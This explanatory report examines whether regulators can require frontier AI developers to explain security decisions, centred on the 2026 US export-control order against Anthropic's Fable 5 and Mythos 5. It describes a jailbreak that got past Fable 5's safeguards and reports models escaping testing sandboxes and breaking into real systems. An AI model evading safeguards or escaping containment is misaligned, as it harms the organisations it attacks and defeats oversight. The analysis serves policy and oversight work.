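# Whether frontier AI developers can be required to explain their model-security decisions to regulators

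## What a model-security decision is and what explaining one involves

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies decide how to guard their models against theft and misuse, how to keep a model under control during testing, and when to put it on sale. Until recently, they also largely decided how much to tell governments about these decisions. Two developments in 2026 made that arrangement harder to defend. In June, the US government placed two Anthropic models under export controls for eighteen days. Over the summer, models from several companies escaped their testing environments and some hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic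 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The question of explanation arises because the government is responsible for public safety, but the developer knows more about the model. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts these among the things that policymakers often lack, some of them because they are proprietary. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator has no independent way to learn that such a model exists. Both sides also have reasons to keep some information secret, since the developer has trade secrets, the government has national security to protect, and a detailed account of the developer's defences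 would help an attacker. In a study of how to protect models from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) accepted that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share outside the company. It still held that policymakers must be able to engage with those teams, because one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences well beyond its employer.

### Four kinds of decision

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The California Legislature defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. For a frontier model, the list takes up terabytes of storage. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in building a model: the data, the research and the computing power. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's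 GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those expenses. To run the model, the thief needs only a comparatively cheap supply of computing power and a description of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights. A stolen copy cannot be recovered. By RAND's count, a model that ranked among the best of its day had already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice.

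Deciding how to protect a model's weights largely means deciding which people and software can read them. For example, a developer might let staff and programs use the weights only through an interface that makes them hard to copy. RAND thought this was feasible because most work with a model does not require reading the weights in full.

Ordinary users don't have access to the weights. They send requests to a model running on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, which lets the developer add safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers can train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they can analyze patterns of misuse after the fact. They can also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange as it happens and block the reply when the request or the output looks harmful. A thief running stolen weights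 on private machines would face no classifiers, so the developer's safeguards depend on how well it protects the weights.

Deciding how strictly to set a classifier means balancing the harmful requests it misses against the harmless ones it blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers of Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic called these needless refusals a "safety margin" and had made that margin much larger than at any earlier launch. As a result, fewer harmful requests got through, but users with reasonable requests were refused.

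The margin also limits the effect of jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguished them by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or perhaps ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so it has to decide how difficult to make them and which ones to repair first.

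Containment guards against danger from the model itself. Developers test new models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from outside systems, and must decide how tight to make them, including whether the model may reach the internet and who watches what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives sandboxes as the main measure during research. OpenAI had already concluded, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company restricted internet access and now monitors every internal use in which a model works with tools.

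Finally, a developer decides whether to release a model, to whom, and whether to withdraw it. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It suspended both three days later, when the export controls barred access by foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic later held back models without being ordered to. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

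That pause is easy to confuse with another step Amodei announced in the same essay, a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of Anthropic's next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the more exact account of the delay. Deciding when to train a model is different from deciding how to secure one, although Amodei gave better security as one purpose of the delay.

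### Facts, reasons and proof

"Explain" can mean at least three things here: disclosing a decision, giving a reason for it, or proving that it was sound. Much of the argument about transparency confuses them. Anthropic disclosed a decision when it published the fact that it had paused general release. It also gave a reason, which was that its classifiers were, in Amodei's words as quoted by CyberScoop, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". To prove that the pause was long enough, or that some later release was safe, Anthropic would have to say what the standard was, show how it had measured the classifiers against it, and let somebody check.

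A developer can disclose a lot without giving its reasons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities of the models they use internally, how they use them, what safety measures apply and who governs them. A regulator with all of that information would know what the developer had done, but might still not know why it had chosen these measures over others, or what it had considered and rejected.

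Reasons connect the facts to an aim. Anthropic said it accepted that Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate users with refusals because the margin allowed it to make the model's other capabilities widely available. A regulator can use this reason to ask whether the aim is proper and whether fewer refusals would have achieved it. But a sincere reason can support a poor decision, and the regulator couldn't tell from this one whether the margin was too narrow or covered the wrong requests.

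Proof also requires a standard of adequacy and evidence that the decision meets it. When Anthropic published its account in June 2026, the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic and several partners were drafting a proposal that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. Evidence is also limited. Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how skilfully people had looked, and someone could still find one later.

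In other industries, an explanation that aims at proof is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but concedes that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If OpenAI is right, a government that insisted on proof to that standard would be asking for something developers cannot yet supply. A demand for facts or reasons does not face this obstacle, because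 developers already have them or ought to.

### Four ways of obtaining an explanation

The least confrontational arrangement is standing publication, in which a statute requires developers to publish certain documents at set times or on set occasions without anyone having to request them. California's statute, for example, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model. Because anyone can read these documents, including attackers and competitors, the California Legislature allowed developers to redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A large developer that fails to publish, or that makes a materially false statement about these matters, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's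 Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A developer that discovers something has gone wrong must send an agency an incident report within a fixed time, normally 15 days in California. Officials read the report, but the public generally does not, because the statute exempts it from the state's public records law. A large developer that fails to report faces the same maximum penalty, and the statute's ban on materially false statements covers what a developer tells the agency about catastrophic risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that incident reports capture failures but miss the ongoing operations that come before them. A developer could therefore run a badly contained model for a long time and, with luck, never have to file a report.

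A formal demand is initiated by the regulator, as when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, requests information under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documentation that the Act already requires it to keep, or for any further information needed to judge whether it is complying. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and name the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider that doesn't answer the Commission breaches its duty to supply the information, and one that answers through lawyers remains fully responsible for what they say.

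This method gives a regulator the most control over the topic, and the regulator can use it to demand reasons as well as facts where reasons bear on compliance. But the regulator has to know enough to ask. Normally it establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then compels disclosure, then judges compliance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that this sequence can stall at the first step when a company keeps a model to itself, because the regulator would need the undisclosed information to show that it has authority over the model.

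The remaining way is for the government to restrict a model and wait for the developer to offer an explanation in order to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it went through the evidence with officials and built a new classifier. The explanation is meant for the agency that imposed the restriction, and outsiders learn only what the two sides publish. A developer that stays silent breaks no law, but the restriction stays in place, and having a major product off the market may hurt a company much more than a $1 million fine. Lying is riskier, because it is a federal crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency about a material matter, and a developer caught doing so could hardly expect the agency to accept its next assurance.

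### Legal duties and voluntary undertakings

A developer that explains itself to get a restriction lifted is under pressure to explain but has no duty to, which affects what a government can enforce afterwards. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risk, as a "voluntary framework". The company first issued the policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A developer may revise a purely voluntary document whenever it likes without having to explain the change. California's statute, by contrast, requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and, if it changes the framework materially, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is one of the few express legal requirements to give reasons.

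Some commitments are voluntary in name only, or nearly so. On the day the export controls were lifted, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented the promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and named no penalty for breaking them. Its two newest models had just been out of general use for more than two weeks, so it had obvious reasons to offer a lot. The November delay in training was much more voluntary, since Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it.

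A developer's explanation may have legal consequences even if nobody could have required it. The California Legislature prohibited frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition is not limited to the documents that the statute requires. So a developer may be free not to explain why it held a model back, but liable if it gives an explanation that misleads people about a catastrophic risk.

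## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily explained the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to the US government before releasing the model. The Commerce Department later used export law to force Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market, and Anthropic explained Fable 5's safeguards again to get the model back on sale. In the published parts of its letters, the department never ordered Anthropic to explain anything, but it still received a detailed explanation.

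### Before the release

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days later, describes how the company worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), private organisations and its own staff to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The testers spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic warned publicly at the launch that jailbreaks would remain possible. It planned to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down the attacks that succeeded. To support this monitoring, it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

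It is less clear whether the government agreed to the release. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had given several notices of the planned date and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a stronger claim by the company, that it had explicit approval. No law required Anthropic to get the government's approval, or even to confirm that it had no objection. An executive order of 2 June had set up a scheme for sharing models with the government before release, but it was voluntary and agencies had not finished building it. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had acknowledged this possibility itself, but the two sides disagreed about whether it was a reason to hold the model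 back.

### Amazon's report and the calls of 12 June

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon called administration officials about the findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' sources, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) also reports, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, that the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If so, officials were seeking outside evidence about the model within two days of its launch.

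Officials also differ on how much they relied on Amazon. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the government's testing centre for AI models was then called. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

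On Friday 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. According to this source, the deadline came hours before the written order and had no legal document behind it, though some later accounts attach it to the order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broader jailbreak, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by about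 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export, with immediate effect. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model anywhere abroad or to give any foreign national access to it. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export". Lutnick explained how to apply and said that the requirement would last until further notice, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

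Lutnick's stated reason differed from the one officials had given by telephone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that he mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Amazon. He named a legal ground for acting but didn't give the facts that had led him to it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence ground some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that ground to cover every foreign person worldwide.

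Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, the order took both models away from Americans too, and Lutnick knew it would. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary Zvi Mowshowitz wrote while the models were still offline, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call between Lutnick and Amodei that evening. In that account, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei said the order meant "we can't have the model out".

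The formal order required Anthropic to stop exporting without a licence. The informal requests were to withdraw the models and, on the administration's account, to repair the flaw if Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 available. The published passages of Lutnick's letter contain no instruction to fix the jailbreak, hand over test results or justify Anthropic's safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak

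David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a way around the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or take the model down, and Amodei declined. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He denied that Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government had anything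 to do with the order.

According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

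These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Anthropic did not deny that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5, or that it had kept the model running until the letter came. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the model is weaker. He presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is at least partly second-hand. Anthropic later repaired the flaw by training a new classifier, which it may have been unable to do in an afternoon. But Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and taking it down, and Anthropic was able to take it down, because it did so that night. Even Mowshowitz, who thought Amazon's finding was trivial, thought Anthropic should have suspended the model while it argued its case.

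Anthropic's complaint about the evidence also needs some qualification. By the evening of 12 June it had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, so it had something concrete to test. But the government had not confirmed that this was the right report or that it covered the whole concern. There was some reason to doubt that it did, because the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Anthropic, officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

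Most outside opinion on how serious the jailbreak was favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and the model had done what it was meant to do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Neither piece of evidence is quite independent, though. Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and she thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. If she was right, the signatories were relying on what others said about it.

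### The explanation and the return of the models

Anthropic began its second explanation almost at once, holding virtual meetings with officials about specific security issues and sending technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June. The public learned little about what they discussed. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria he would use to lift the restriction. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. Their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), requested a reply by 26 June.

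That day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could limit who used it. Fable 5 was meant for everyone, so its return depended much more on its safeguards.

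On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic published its explanation on 30 June. It had tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had not mentioned that demonstration in its 12 June statement, which described only minor vulnerabilities. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into Fable 5's safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

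The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might obtain from a harder target. Mowshowitz did not think the model had got past its restraints, but he said the best argument for the officials was that getting past them at all would matter more than the absence of damage. He proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then try to exploit it through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. If they did no better than with the weaker models, the officials would have much less reason to worry. Anthropic's published explanation does not describe such a test.

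Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and said it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 now passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The company admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary customers too.

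Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of their opinion, and it includes no test results or testing date. If the original safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's view supports Anthropic's claim that a minor bypass did not justify the order. It is unclear from Lutnick's published remarks whether the comparison with other models, the new classifier or Anthropic's promises changed his mind. In August, five senators were still asking for the criteria for imposing and lifting such restrictions. In the same letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked what legal authority the administration had for telling a developer to modify a model under threat of export controls.

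### What Anthropic undertook

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which the law firm Spencer Fane lists in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day, in more detail:

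1. **Access before release.** When a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners get early access to it and to its safeguards. They can run their own tests before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also send officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
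3. **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared but voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic's second commitment comes closest to a duty to explain, because officials would learn what had gone wrong and what the company had done about it. The first would let them test a safeguard without relying on the company's description. But Anthropic kept much discretion in both. It did not define a "significant" jailbreak or a material advance, and it set no deadlines. It also did not promise to answer every question officials asked, or to justify a decision they disliked.

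On the published terms, nobody could go to court to make Anthropic keep any of these promises. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms behind Lutnick's three remain undisclosed. The government's remedy is to reimpose the licence requirement, which Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". A new requirement would be binding, and breaking it could again bring criminal and civil penalties. The words "should circumstances change" mean that the government could reimpose the requirement even if Anthropic kept every promise, since Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

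The case is therefore only limited evidence that regulators can compel developers to explain their security decisions. Anthropic explained its safeguards to get its models back on sale, and neither Lutnick's published letters nor the administration's public account relied on any general duty to do so. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised the company's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route, but he did not name a power to demand answers. The threat of such limits may be enough in many cases. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol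 to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's testing environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. One of the models was Mythos 5. On 10 August, twenty-two members of the House wrote to Amodei to ask, among other things, whether the company had shared information about the incidents with law enforcement or government agencies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its June undertakings. It is hard to say whether they could have, because the public does not know if "malicious activity" in Lutnick's letter includes a break-in by Anthropic's own model during a test.

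Lutnick evidently saw no breach. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that an interviewer asked him at the start of September, a month after the disclosure, whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he said. "They've done what we asked." Under his letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department judges whether there has been a breach.

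## US federal powers to demand answers, and the reasons the government owes in return

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, lets the Commerce Department demand records, information and sworn testimony. In the published parts of his letters, Lutnick relied on a licence requirement instead. Kessler could have mentioned subpoenas when Representative Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward.

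### The licence requirement as a demand for explanation

The Act covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly contain public rules for every exporter. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually required licences for dealings with particular customers, and public restrictions often followed. Lutnick used this established power on an unprecedented scale.

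A company that receives such a letter can stop exporting or apply for a licence. In the application it has to identify the parties, describe the item and state what the recipient will do with it, and officials can ask for more information. In practice the applicant carries the burden, because the export is unlawful until officials approve it and they don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

This procedure suits a shipment of chips to a named buyer. Anthropic could not have listed the future users of Fable 5, so it would have had to argue that its safeguards and account checks kept dangerous abilities away from foreign military users, which is in effect an argument that the model was secure. Lutnick lifted the requirement by letter, so the episode produced no published licensing decision from which other developers could learn how strong such an argument has to be.

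Exporters must also keep records of regulated transactions for five years and produce them when the bureau asks. These records include memoranda, notes and correspondence as well as contracts. If a developer's staff wrote down why they thought a model was safe to offer abroad, the bureau might be able to obtain that note.

The subpoena power is more direct. Under *§ 4820. Enforcement*, whose official text is on govinfo, the Secretary may obtain books, records and "any other information" from anyone subject to the Act, and may summon people to testify under oath. Under a later part of the section, reproduced by FindLaw, a federal court can order a company that refuses a subpoena to comply, and can punish disobedience as contempt. The power remains in force without renewal because the statute, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's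 *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

The Secretary may use this power only to enforce the export statute. Lutnick could probably have asked which foreign customers had used Fable 5, how Anthropic detected users in China, and what the company knew about the bypass while it kept the model running. He would have had a harder time justifying questions about why Anthropic delayed a training run, or how it contains a model that only its American staff can use.

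Within that limit, an official can demand reasons as well as facts, for example by asking an executive under oath why the company chose one classifier setting over another. Proof is harder to get this way, because Congress set no security standard that the answers must meet, and a truthful witness may reply that the company never made a formal assessment.

### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

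Lutnick based the licence requirement on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. In section 4817, Congress told the Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It gave "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, so it plainly had is-informed letters in mind.

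However, the Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". To identify a technology, several agencies must consider how controls would affect its development in the United States and whether controls would limit its spread abroad, and they must allow a period for public notice and comment. If officials never did this for frontier models, the section does not support Lutnick's letter. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for threats too urgent to wait for public comment. This is a reasonable reading of "interim", but it gives "identified" little meaning.

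Section 744.22(b) avoids the difficulty because the bureau can apply it to any item subject to the regulations. It applies only when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order restricted all foreign nationals, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd for that reason. It also notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

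The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that criticised the restrictions, pointed out that users of a cloud service can easily disguise their location and do not have to state their nationality when they register. If so, a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have stopped few of the people Lutnick was worried about, which is an argument for the broader restrictions. R Street concluded instead that export controls do not work on a product with no physical stock to inspect. An American could still query the model and forward its answers to anyone.

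### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Under the regulations, a company exports when it sends an item out of the United States, and makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that whether Anthropic was exporting depends on whether the government is controlling a model's weights, its outputs or all access to it.

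The weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

A model's output might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Anthropic may therefore be releasing technology if its model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool. Lutnick did not rely on this theory, though. He named the two models but no kinds of output, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use. The theory would better support a narrower order restricting particular dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers were already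 supposed to block.

That leaves access to the running model, which is what nearly all of Anthropic's customers lost. The government's best argument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model can acquire much of the first one's ability without anyone copying the weights. On this view, a company that sells unlimited answers is gradually handing over the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the danger, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

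The bureau's past positions suggest the opposite. In 2016 it explained that a brief look at an item or potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal the technology itself. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the weights, the architecture or the source code. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

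*Harvard Law Review* adds a comparison with object code, which computers run but people cannot easily read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat service should not count as a release just because someone could use it to distill the model.

The comparison is imperfect. Someone who distils a model needs only to imitate what it does, not to recover its hidden workings, so distillation may harm the developer more than reverse engineering would. But this weakens the government's case, because a successful imitator still has not received the technology that the regulations control. The exclusion also applies only to foreign nationals inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an export, although an online customer abroad does not receive the code either.

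In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote use of items already subject to the regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence of that than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

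Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that its maker has already distributed widely, an argument *Harvard Law Review* considers plausible. But this is hard to reconcile with the company's stronger argument that customers never receive the model, which implies that Anthropic has hardly distributed it.

The government has a good case for controlling weights, an arguable one for controlling particular outputs and a weak one for controlling ordinary access. Commerce could make later controls easier to defend by publishing them. Mayer Brown suggests a rule that sets technical thresholds for all developers, using the bureau's temporary category for items not yet on its control list. Developers would then know in advance which abilities worried officials, but Congress or the courts would still have to resolve the question of remote access.

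### Information demands outside export law

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial capacity for national defence, gives the President a broader power to demand information. Officials can use it to require reports, records and sworn testimony from any person, and the Commerce Department has long used it to send compulsory surveys to whole industries. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

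In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to create something close to a general federal duty to explain model security. Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell Commerce their training plans, how they protected the training process and the weights, the results of safety tests, and the measures they had taken in response. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter and ask follow-up questions. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty.

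Trump's revocation did not repeal section 705, so a President could use the section again for a new reporting duty, though it lapses unless Congress renews that part of the Act. A developer could also object that questions about a chatbot's safeguards have little to do with administering a statute on defence production. The military title of the US Code contains a similar power, which CustomsMobile's *§ 4818. Data collection authority of President* reproduces as of January 2026. The same objection would apply there, since the President may use that power only to administer certain chapters of the title.

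Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised a different use of the Defense Production Act when he met Anthropic in February 2026. He warned that he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This would have given the government Claude, but no explanation of how Anthropic secured it.

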